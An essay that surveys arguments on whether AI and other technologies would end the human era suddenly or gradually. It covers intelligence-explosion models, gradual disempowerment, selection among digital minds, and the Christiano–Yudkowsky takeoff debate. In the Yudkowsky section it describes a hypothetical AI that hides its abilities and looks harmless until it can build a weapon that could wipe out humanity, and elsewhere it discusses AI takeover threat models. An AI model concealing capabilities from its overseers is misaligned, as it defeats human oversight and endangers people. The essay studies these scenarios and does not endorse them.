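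Anthropic's Claude models give a rough estimate of how much productivity rises with each point a model scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The three numbers then multiply to a little under 0.6, so the loop does not sustain itself. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

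The fourfold gain is the engineers' estimate and probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the effect of each point is probably growing. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of the training process are counted. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent and the loop would already sustain itself. However, research effort may also have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

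In a note on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the staff and computing power that companies keep adding, so AI can improve very fast without the loop sustaining itself.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. From 1971 to 2014, computer chips doubled in capacity every two years, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold.

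Chalmers also considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, and that to 2.5 percent, a system can improve itself forever without getting more than about 21 percent above its starting point. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a similar machine, which improves endlessly but never reaches twice its original intelligence. The claim that growth has a ceiling is much stronger than the claim that k is below 1, which would slow growth without stopping it. Thorstad's figures support only the weaker claim, because chips kept doubling.

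They kept doubling because the industry put in far more labour and money. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, as long as research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. Human researchers are slow to train, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow.

Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the problem, whoever works on it, so artificial researchers will run out of easy ideas too. He is probably right, but this is evidence only about d, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most of his examples, such as drug discovery, the product isn't used in further research. (Chips are a partial exception, because engineers design them on computers.) His figures are therefore of little use for estimating pq, the part of k that comes from AI helping to improve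 itself. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly concludes that even if returns to research were worse than present estimates, that alone would not rule out explosive economic growth.

Thorstad has a stronger case against Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers remarks that Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single, early moment in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Many people were also more intelligent than Turing but could not design what he designed, so the example does not link intelligence to design ability.

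Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likens agents to robots that quickly pick the apples within reach and then stop. A robot that can reach 40 percent of the apples leaves the rest, and a second robot of the same height adds nothing. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, two changes from AI cut the time by about 1 percent each, while one human idea cut it by 21 percent. More capable models, like taller robots, will reach more, so new models should bring jumps in progress. Progress becomes explosive only if each doubling in the length of task that agents can handle produces more than one doubling in the next generation.

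Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

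The transistor example shows that "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers grants that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues avoids this problem because the product of their three numbers is the same whatever scale they use for capabilities. But doubling algorithmic efficiency is not the same as doubling intelligence. By their figures, ten doublings of efficiency with the same computing power would add about 45 points to the index, almost three times the gap between the two Claude models. Nobody knows whether that gain would be comparable to the gap between a mouse and a person.

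### Computing power and experiments

A chain of work can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the work can speed up and one-tenth cannot. If the nine-tenths become s times faster, the whole process becomes

1/(0.1 + 0.9/s)

times faster. That is 5.3 times for s = 10 and 9.9 times for s = 1,000, and it never gets to ten.

Experiments may well be the slow part of AI research, because they need scarce chips and take time to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and only 10 percent to the final training of models. If experiments and research ability cannot substitute for each other, more capable AI will mostly wait for results. An attempt to measure how far they can was inconclusive.

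In the fastest case of the doubling example, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If one month of every doubling consists of experiments that nobody can shorten, and only the rest shrinks, ten doublings take 32 months instead of 24. If six months cannot shrink, they take 72. Any fixed delay, however short, also means that A never becomes infinite, because no doubling can take less time than the delay. The end could still be sudden with a delay of one month, but hardly with a delay of six.

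More chips would shorten the experiments, and AI earns money that can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model but expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. Making and running more chips requires building factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can make every step of that process thousands of times more efficient overnight.

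Better algorithms might also be useless without more computing power for training. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, capabilities equal T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing. They answer that researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs only because computing power kept growing. An AI with fixed computing power could look for algorithms that make better use of it. Nobody has tested this at the scale an explosion would need.

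These limits weaken the case for Vinge's timetable of days or months much more than the case for a transition over a few years, which would still be sudden.

### From superhuman machines to human nature

Good's conclusion is about how people would compare with machines, and Chalmers's is that superintelligence will exist. Even if both are right and superintelligence arrives within a few years, billions of people could keep exactly the feelings, attachments and abilities they have today.

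The argument leads fairly directly to displacement. People stop being the most capable agents as soon as there is superintelligence, provided that it is broad. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration may come first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A machine that excelled only at those could not run a government.

People might also keep control of a machine that is better than they are at everything. In the fuller quotation on Bookmate, Good says the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. If it were, those who gave it orders would still shape events. Chalmers doubts that people could live for long as the inferiors of such machines, because the machines would think so much faster. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*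 (2014) expects a slow takeoff but still concludes that people would eventually have to hand over power to minds that can keep up. People could therefore be displaced without an intelligence explosion, though probably not suddenly.

Chalmers distinguishes four possible places for people in a world with superintelligence:

| Outcome | What happens to people | The human era | Human nature |
|---|---|---|---|
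| Extinction | They die out | Ends | Nobody is left to have it, though nobody has been altered |
| Isolation | They live apart from the machines | Ends outside their own world | Continues |
| Inferiority | They share a world with far more capable machines | Ends | Continues |
| Integration | They become superintelligent themselves | Ends for those who do not join | May end |

Of the outcomes Chalmers considers for humans after a singularity, only integration with the machines would alter human nature. People could integrate by enhancing their brains or by uploading them, either by scanning the whole brain or by replacing it part by part. Chalmers thinks that people who wanted to match the machines would probably have to give up the biological brain altogether in the long run.

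The argument needs four more premises to get from superintelligence to altered human beings. Uploading or deep enhancement must work. Whoever controls the technology, human or machine, must want to use it on people. Almost everyone must undergo it, since 400 million people would stay as they are if one person in twenty refused. And those who undergo it must lose the traits typical of human beings. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. For human nature to end suddenly, all four would also have to come true within a few years.

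The premise about losing human traits is the easiest to overlook. Chalmers expects uploads to have much the same basic values as the people they come from, and a faithful copy of a jealous or grieving person would presumably still be jealous or grieving. Uploading would remove the body, and with it hunger and ageing, but most of human psychology would disappear only if someone edited the copies. The copy might also be a different person from the original, in which case uploading everyone would drive humans extinct and replace them without altering anyone.

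However, displacement could make alteration more likely. Chalmers would much rather people were the machines' peers than their inferiors, and of his four outcomes, only becoming superintelligent allows people to be peers. People who had just lost their influence might accept changes they would have refused before.

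## Theory: the argument for a gradual, unnoticed end

The case for a sudden end starts from a single feedback loop among machines. Proponents of a gradual end instead describe several separate processes, most of which don't require an intelligence explosion. People may alter themselves for ordinary reasons, competition may favour those who give up human traits, or institutions may stop needing people. Some of these processes could go unnoticed, as the gradual version requires, but others would be visible and still hard for anyone to stop.

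### One welcome change after another

In a passage from *Homo Deus* quoted in LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*, Harari predicts that people will change one feature after another in pursuit of health, happiness and power, "until they will no longer be human". He thinks this has already begun, in decisions as ordinary as trying a better antidepressant or giving a smartphone a little more control over one's life. People could become posthuman this way without anyone wanting to, as long as each person wants the next improvement.

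In *On Homo Deus*, Hanson complains that Harari gives no argument for expecting *Homo sapiens* to upgrade itself step by step. Harari comes closest when he remarks that no clear line separates healing from upgrading. Medicine usually begins by helping people who have fallen below the norm, and the same tools can later take others above it.

Healing can raise the norm even if doctors only treat people well below it. Suppose that memory follows a normal distribution, and that doctors treat the lowest tenth of the population until they reach the average. These people start about 1.75 standard deviations below it, so the average of the whole population rises by a tenth of that, or 0.18 standard deviations. If doctors then treat the new lowest tenth, who were healthy by the old standard, the average rises by about another 0.12. But nobody ends up above the best of the original population, and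 people become more alike, so healing alone doesn't take anyone out of the human range. That only happens if people who are already average or better want the treatment too.

Competition could give people a reason to alter themselves. In *Transhumanism*, a short article for *Foreign Policy*, Fukuyama (2004) asks whether anyone could hold back if others moved ahead. He doesn't expect society to convert to transhumanism suddenly, but thinks we may "nibble at biotechnology's tempting offerings" without realising the moral harm, because each small step looks reasonable. He adds that our good traits are tied to our bad ones, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. If he is right, a single step could remove more of human nature than anyone chose to give up.

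Good intentions can also contribute to a gradual end of human nature. *The Body Shop*, a review of *Our Posthuman Future* in The Nation, gives an example. Researchers hoped to treat diabetes with stem cells from cloned embryos, which take human eggs to make. Treating all 17 million American diabetics, at 10 to 100 eggs each, would have taken 170 million to 1.7 billion eggs, and critics feared that poor women would end up supplying them. The Nobel laureate Paul Berg thought that researchers might find the substances in an egg that direct an embryo's development and put them into a skin cell instead. This would prevent the exploitation, but it would also remove another obstacle to complete control over human reproduction. The review cites the bioethicist Eric Juengst, who points out that we could successfully handle every such dilemma and still end up in a society none of us would want to live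 in.

In his best-known warning, which The Nation quotes from his book, Fukuyama says we may cross the divide between human and posthuman history without noticing, because we will have lost sight of what the human essence was. He expects drugs to bring about most of the change before genetic engineering does, and says Prozac and Ritalin nudge girls and boys towards the same self-satisfied, compliant personality.

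Human nature can end unnoticed only if people lose the standard by which they would notice. The reviewer objects that Fukuyama never had such a standard. When he finally says what he wants to protect, he names "the full range of our complex, evolved natures", which is a circular definition of human nature. The objection is fair, but the change could go unnoticed whether or not human nature has an essence. It is enough that each generation compares itself only with its parents, as in the example of the drifting trait.

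People do have older standards to compare themselves with, though. In an excerpt from *Homo Deus*, Harari says that the deep structures of the mind have stayed the same since biblical times, which is why we still find ourselves in Confucius and Sophocles. A population that could not understand Sophocles' Oedipus would therefore have evidence that it had changed, but it could explain this evidence away. Readers who had never felt grief might take *Hamlet* for a description of an illness that medicine had since cured. They would know that they differed from us, but they would consider the difference progress. The end seems more likely to go unrecognised in this way than because people had generally forgotten what they used to be like.

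### Selection once constraints loosen

Harari's process is driven by what people want, but Kaj Sotala describes one that could change the species even if most people disliked the result. His essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) begins with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus (the molecule that carries its genes) into a dish with the raw materials for copying it. Once the RNA had multiplied, he moved some of it to a fresh dish, and he did this repeatedly. The virus normally needs genes for such things as its protein coat, but in the dish those genes only slowed copying, and the strands that copied themselves fastest came to outnumber the rest. After 74 generations, the RNA, which became known as Spiegelman's monster, had shrunk from 4,500 bases, the units of its code, to 220. It had lost 95 percent of its length, but only about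 4 percent in each generation if it shrank at a steady rate.

Sotala argues that humans keep their traits, as viruses in nature keep their genes, because the environment makes them useful. Fish that live in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years. Telling stories, enjoying company and being a distinct individual have survived because we have never been able to merge our minds, rewrite our desires, hand over all our thinking or copy ourselves. Technology may remove these limits one by one, and people who then drop traits they no longer need may outcompete those who keep them.

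Sotala takes two of his cases from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, people pay outside programs to do their arithmetic, then to handle language, then to make decisions about their lives, until no conscious experience is left. In the other, people upload their minds, and the uploads that do the most valuable work make the most copies of themselves. Humour, love, art and sport helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they will help uploads. Evolution might instead favour what Bostrom calls "non-stop high-intensity drudgery".

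How long this takes depends on how fast the competitors reproduce. Suppose that one individual in a million has a variant that gives it 1 + s times as many descendants per generation as everyone else. The ratio of those with the variant to those without it then grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so the variant reaches half the population after about

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + s)

generations.

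| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations until half the population has the variant | If a generation takes 25 years | If a generation takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,388 | 34,700 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 2.8 years |
| 100% | 20 | 500 years | 20 weeks |

Selection among people who have children in the usual way is so slow that other changes would almost certainly overtake it. But if minds could copy themselves every week, a trait that gave them a 10 percent advantage would take over in less than three years. Once such minds existed, selection could end human nature suddenly as easily as gradually.

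The analogy with the dish has two weak points. Spiegelman did everything for the RNA that its lost genes had once done, whereas a society of people who no longer enjoyed one another's company might be unable to cooperate. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution would take such a course by default. Temptation and selection can also work against each other. Sotala fears that people will edit their desires until they are always satisfied and do only the minimum needed to survive. But those people would lose any competition, and selection would favour those who had refused to edit their desires in this way.

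The outsourcing case could go unnoticed, because the programs would keep a person's behaviour much the same while the experience behind it disappeared. The copying case would be obvious, and it requires that nobody can call off the competition. Unlike RNA strands, people might be able to make a treaty to end it. If evolution does tend this way, Bostrom thinks the only way to prevent the outcome is a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, which could control what evolution rewards. A world government is one possible form. Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

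### A takeoff that goes fairly well

Raymond Arnold applies the same reasoning to people who expect to muddle through an AI takeoff, with business more or less as usual, only faster. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he grants them a great deal. Superintelligence is somewhat nice, experiments on weaker systems are informative, defensive AI catches any system that tries to run away, and Earth starts out as a protected zone. What is missing is a full solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably want what people want. Arnold still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years. Others might have to upload themselves or leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. (He thinks 80 years is very unrealistic, and so are the friendly assumptions.)

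His reasons come largely from Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. If even one lineage sets out to seize as many resources as it can, its descendants will do the same. For a while there is enough for everybody, as in the past few centuries, when wealth grew faster than population. Then the untapped resources of the solar system run out. If no single power can restrain all the competitors, evolution determines what survives. Because digital minds may run hundreds or thousands of times faster than ours, a few decades could contain thousands of years of their history.

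Arnold doesn't assume that these minds are cruel. He describes playing *Factorio*, a computer game about building industry on a planet with native creatures. He tried to spare them, but the only oil he could find at first was in the middle of one of their colonies, and he thought how convenient it would be if the colony weren't there. He eventually found oil elsewhere, but it took a lot of time. He recognises that a video game is weak evidence, so he adds real cases, such as the United States taking land from Native Americans.

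The argument depends on coordination coming too late. Arnold accepts that superintelligent minds would probably see the danger and could agree to prevent it. But they would have to do so while those who cared still dominated, and a delay of a year might be too long. According to Arnold, Hanson replies that a permanent guard against such evolution would need an absurd amount of power and might also prevent valuable change. One reader defends muddling through by imagining someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 and wanted to make sure industry went well. That person could not have foreseen most of the consequences, and the reader thinks planning for what we cannot foresee may make things harder.

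Arnold says he is very uncertain about all this. Even if he is right, his account supports only part of the gradual version. An end within 10 to 80 years is too slow to be sudden, but he expects ordinary people to be dismayed by the outcome, so it would be unlikely to go unnoticed.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could be displaced without a machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without people.

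About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Firms make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work, most of the money will no longer go to workers. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. People would also have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which would make them easier to replace.

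Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Those that live on oil revenue need them less and can be less responsive to them. Revenue from AI could have the same effect, and automated security forces would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. In culture, ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could spread ideas that do people no good. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems, though the harm so far is small.

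These systems could in principle keep each other in check, but fixing a problem in one can shift it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that has less need of them.

Economic growth could hide people's loss of influence. Suppose that people receive all of an economy's income at the start, that the economy grows by 10 percent a year, and that people's income grows by 3 percent. After 30 years they are 2.4 times as rich, but their share of income has fallen to 14 percent. The loss would go unnoticed only if people judged their position by how well they live rather than by how much they decide, as many probably would. But Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss with indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of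 laws. If governments published these figures, everyone could see the decline, and it would continue only if everyone stood to lose too much by stopping.

Opponents would also have no culprit to remove and no obvious day on which to protest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

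In the bleakest version, people lose even the means to feed themselves. In another, they resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The human era would end in both versions, although people would still have their human nature.

### Harms that accumulate until something breaks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an accumulative hypothesis in which AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a sudden, irreversible collapse. She compares this to the proverbial frog that stays in slowly heating water.

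In her example, set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

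The danger can build up unnoticed only if nobody adds the harms together. Kasirzadeh thinks nobody does at present, because specialists in social harms such as discrimination and surveillance work apart from those who study catastrophes. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that people could never rebuild. Billions of people would also notice the blackouts, so only the lead-up to the collapse would be gradual. Any survivors would have the same human nature as before.

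### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh as his main examples of a wider failing. He argues that they treat technology as the force that drives history and treat society as passive. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, but real societies also have negative feedback, which counteracts changes the way a thermostat does.

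He begins with interpretation. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.

Such beliefs can turn into collective action. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, but he points to present-day hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and strikes by creative workers over the use of AI. The workers under threat are now often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose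 livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people it has displaced.

Jedlička also expects AI adoption to take different paths in different places. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent disempowerment, but the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Communist Party can control its use in China. Such early political choices can be hard to undo. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railways with different track widths, and in the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make the same gauge standard.

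Even intimate uses of AI could divide people. Some may become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others may respond with what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened.

### The social singularity

Jedlička uses these mechanisms to derive the idea of a social singularity, a break in society caused by expecting the technological Singularity. It happens when people act as if the machines were already on their way, or inevitable, and their reactions become strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it. Ordinary protest or a delayed regulation doesn't count. The break can happen before the technology arrives, or even if it never does.

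A prediction of the Singularity may therefore turn out false because enough people believe it and act to prevent the Singularity. But Jedlička also allows that people may ignore the warnings and the technology may arrive anyway, or that a government may crush an uprising and so entrench the order the rebels opposed. He doubts that anyone could predict the timing, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them.

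A social singularity would count against the claim that a gradual end would go unnoticed, because people who fight over a change have noticed it. Human nature could still end. A social singularity also wouldn't confirm the sudden version, in which the technology itself causes the break.

### Whether resistance would come in time

Defenders can answer that these accounts do not describe an entirely passive society. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes rival blocs, riots and citizens who resist surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and boycotts, and explain why automated policing could make a revolution impossible. This answers only half of the objection, because the reactions in Kasirzadeh's scenario still make matters worse. Resistance leads to more surveillance, and riots add to the chaos.

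Uneven adoption is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues than Jedlička suggests, because they expect countries that hold back to lose power. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that adopts AI without restraint grows by 6 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent. After 25 years, the first is 2.6 times as large as the second. The cautious country could then struggle to defend itself or set international rules. But its people would still live under the older arrangements, so people elsewhere could see what they had given up. Uneven adoption might therefore make the process harder to overlook, even if it didn't stop it.

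A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so workers have the most leverage early on, when they have lost little. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that happens, most people will have little to complain about until their wages fall, and by then employers may already need them much less. Jedlička's best reply is that people who expect the collapse can organise while their wages are still rising, just as a bank's customers can withdraw their money while it is still solvent. It is uncertain whether enough of them would act against their immediate interest because of a forecast, and he doesn't claim to know.

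His critique has less force against stepwise alteration, which need not create a class of losers. Someone whose depression lifts has no reason to resist the change. But some people, including Fukuyama, object in advance. According to The Nation, he backed a bill in Congress to ban human cloning, even for stem-cell research. Doctors who used treatments developed through cloning would have faced ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the bill had become law and researchers in England had then used cloning to find a cure for diabetes, American doctors could not have offered it, and every diabetic in the country would have had a reason to want the law repealed.

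## What each version predicts

If human nature ends, the result may look the same whether it took a week or a century, so evidence can favour one version over the other only if they predict different things beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known attempt to make such a difference measurable. His test is about the speed of AI takeoff and involves no claim about human nature.

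### Christiano's output test

In 2018, Christiano proposed judging takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow, as he predicted it would be, if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before output first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

Something that doubles in n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

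| Time to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the dispute that followed, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years. It also gives Christiano's main reason for expecting an intermediate stage, which is that anyone who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. Growth should therefore average about 19 percent a year for some years before reaching 100 percent.

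According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. What Christiano calls a slow takeoff could be over in about five years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale and short enough to fit the sudden version.

The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with some arithmetic. If AI can replace people at any work, total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that AI output triples every year, that human output grows by 3 percent a year, and that both stand at 100 in year 0:

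| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 90 | 4% |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles between year −4 and year 0 and doubles again within the next year, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet growth doesn't exceed 10 percent until two years before the one-year doubling begins. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people. The economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so takeoff would count as fast. In this model, the threshold between slow and fast takeoff is roughly threefold annual growth in AI output.

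### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the test in an online chat. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend, at about 5 percent growth a year, until AI kills everyone in a matter of seconds. He would call this a fast takeoff, even though nobody would ever record a year of 100 percent growth.

Some of his reasons concern what economic output can measure. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to the economy. A company able to end the world could also build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. An AI might also hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a system with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that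 could wipe out humanity, so its best plan would be to look harmless for the year it takes to get there.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the abilities themselves will grow smoothly. If each fission in a nuclear chain reaction causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size over 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny change in design can therefore make an enormous difference to the outcome. Astral Codex Ten objects that nothing in AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons, so any system that keeps improving itself is past the threshold in some sense.

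Christiano replies that if one machine could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have started the explosion first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so its usefulness would then double in around a year, and faster after that. On regulation, he thinks some countries may refuse to build things, but that the whole world is unlikely to turn down better factories, robots, solar panels and data centres.

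The regulatory argument damages the test most, because it holds even if Christiano is right about AI. Abilities could grow as smoothly as he expects with almost no effect on output.

### What would have settled the dispute

A four-year doubling of output caused by AI would have refuted Yudkowsky's prediction, but Christiano's could not have been refuted in time to be useful, because the evidence against it would have been the end of the world. Astral Codex Ten says the two worlds "look the same until you are dead". Even a fast takeoff would not have shown Christiano to be badly wrong, since he gave it about a one in three chance.

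Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for earlier signs that would distinguish their views. Christiano suggested a year in which AI raised world growth to 10 percent. Yudkowsky agreed that this would sound much more like Christiano's view, but his own view did not rule it out. Christiano also expected spending on AI research, which he put at roughly $10 billion a year in 2021, to reach something like trillions before the end. Yudkowsky at first thought this was more or less impossible under his model. By the next day he could imagine a trillion dollars going into AI research and the fatal system still coming from an odd prototype outside the main effort, so the spending would not have settled the matter either.

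In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet on growth. He put the chance that automation would produce four consecutive years of more than 10 percent growth before 2045 at over 25 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year compounds to 46 percent over four years, less than half of what his original test requires. Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

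Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question that would be settled sooner, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16. If their estimates were exactly 8 and 16 percent, a gold medal would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's way of thinking, while no gold medal would raise the odds in favour of Christiano's by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84). Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much on the result.

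In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold, though commenters under Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met the exact terms. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result tells us little about progress, because the five problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. The medal came earlier than Christiano expected, but this does not show that progress jumped, because smooth progress can also be faster than expected.

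### Capabilities, effects and people

Much of the dispute comes from using one number both for how fast AI's capabilities grow and for how fast they change the economy. Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff in detail, separates the two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he measures takeoff as the time between AI that can automate 20 percent of jobs and AI that can automate all of them. "Can" means that the AI is intelligent enough in theory, though companies may still have to adapt it to each task. Capabilities could therefore take off in three years while their economic effects took twenty.

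AI's effects can also arrive more suddenly than its capabilities improve. Christiano thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused for some unrelated reason to use AI in AI research, and then became willing. Years of gradual improvement would then affect AI research all at once.

Continuous change can also be fast. If the share of jobs that AI could do rose steadily from 20 to 100 percent in one year, it would rise by about 1.5 percentage points a week, and no week would stand out. For this reason, the forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats "slow" and "continuous" as separate properties. As with Kurzweil's lily pads, a steady growth rate can also look like a sudden break. In an Astral Codex Ten example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66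 to 200 transforms society.

Weak economic growth is poor evidence for a sudden takeoff. In a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, one participant argues that if AI has little effect on the economy, people should expect a slow takeoff without economic consequences, unless they have some other reason to expect a jump in what AI can do.

A third process, change in people's own traits, matters more for human nature than either of these, and output hardly measures it. For example, a cheap drug that ended grief might add almost nothing to world output. Christiano's test can therefore give some evidence about how displacement would come, but almost none about alteration.

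### The predictions side by side

| Subject | If the sudden version is true | If the gradual version is true |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | On trend until the break, or steep acceleration for a few years | No single year stands out, and growth may stay ordinary |
| Early warnings | Few that most people believe, or several years of obvious upheaval | Many small signs over decades, which few people add together |
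| Bodies and minds | Typical traits hold steady until close to the end, then change within a few years | Typical traits drift from one generation to the next |
| Political resistance | Little until the last few years, then too late or too weak | Disputes about particular jobs and products, with no lasting majority against the whole |
| Do people alive then agree that an end occurred? | Yes, if they survive | No, apart from a small minority |
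| Can people reverse it? | Hardly, once it has happened | At first, but few want to, and later perhaps nobody can |

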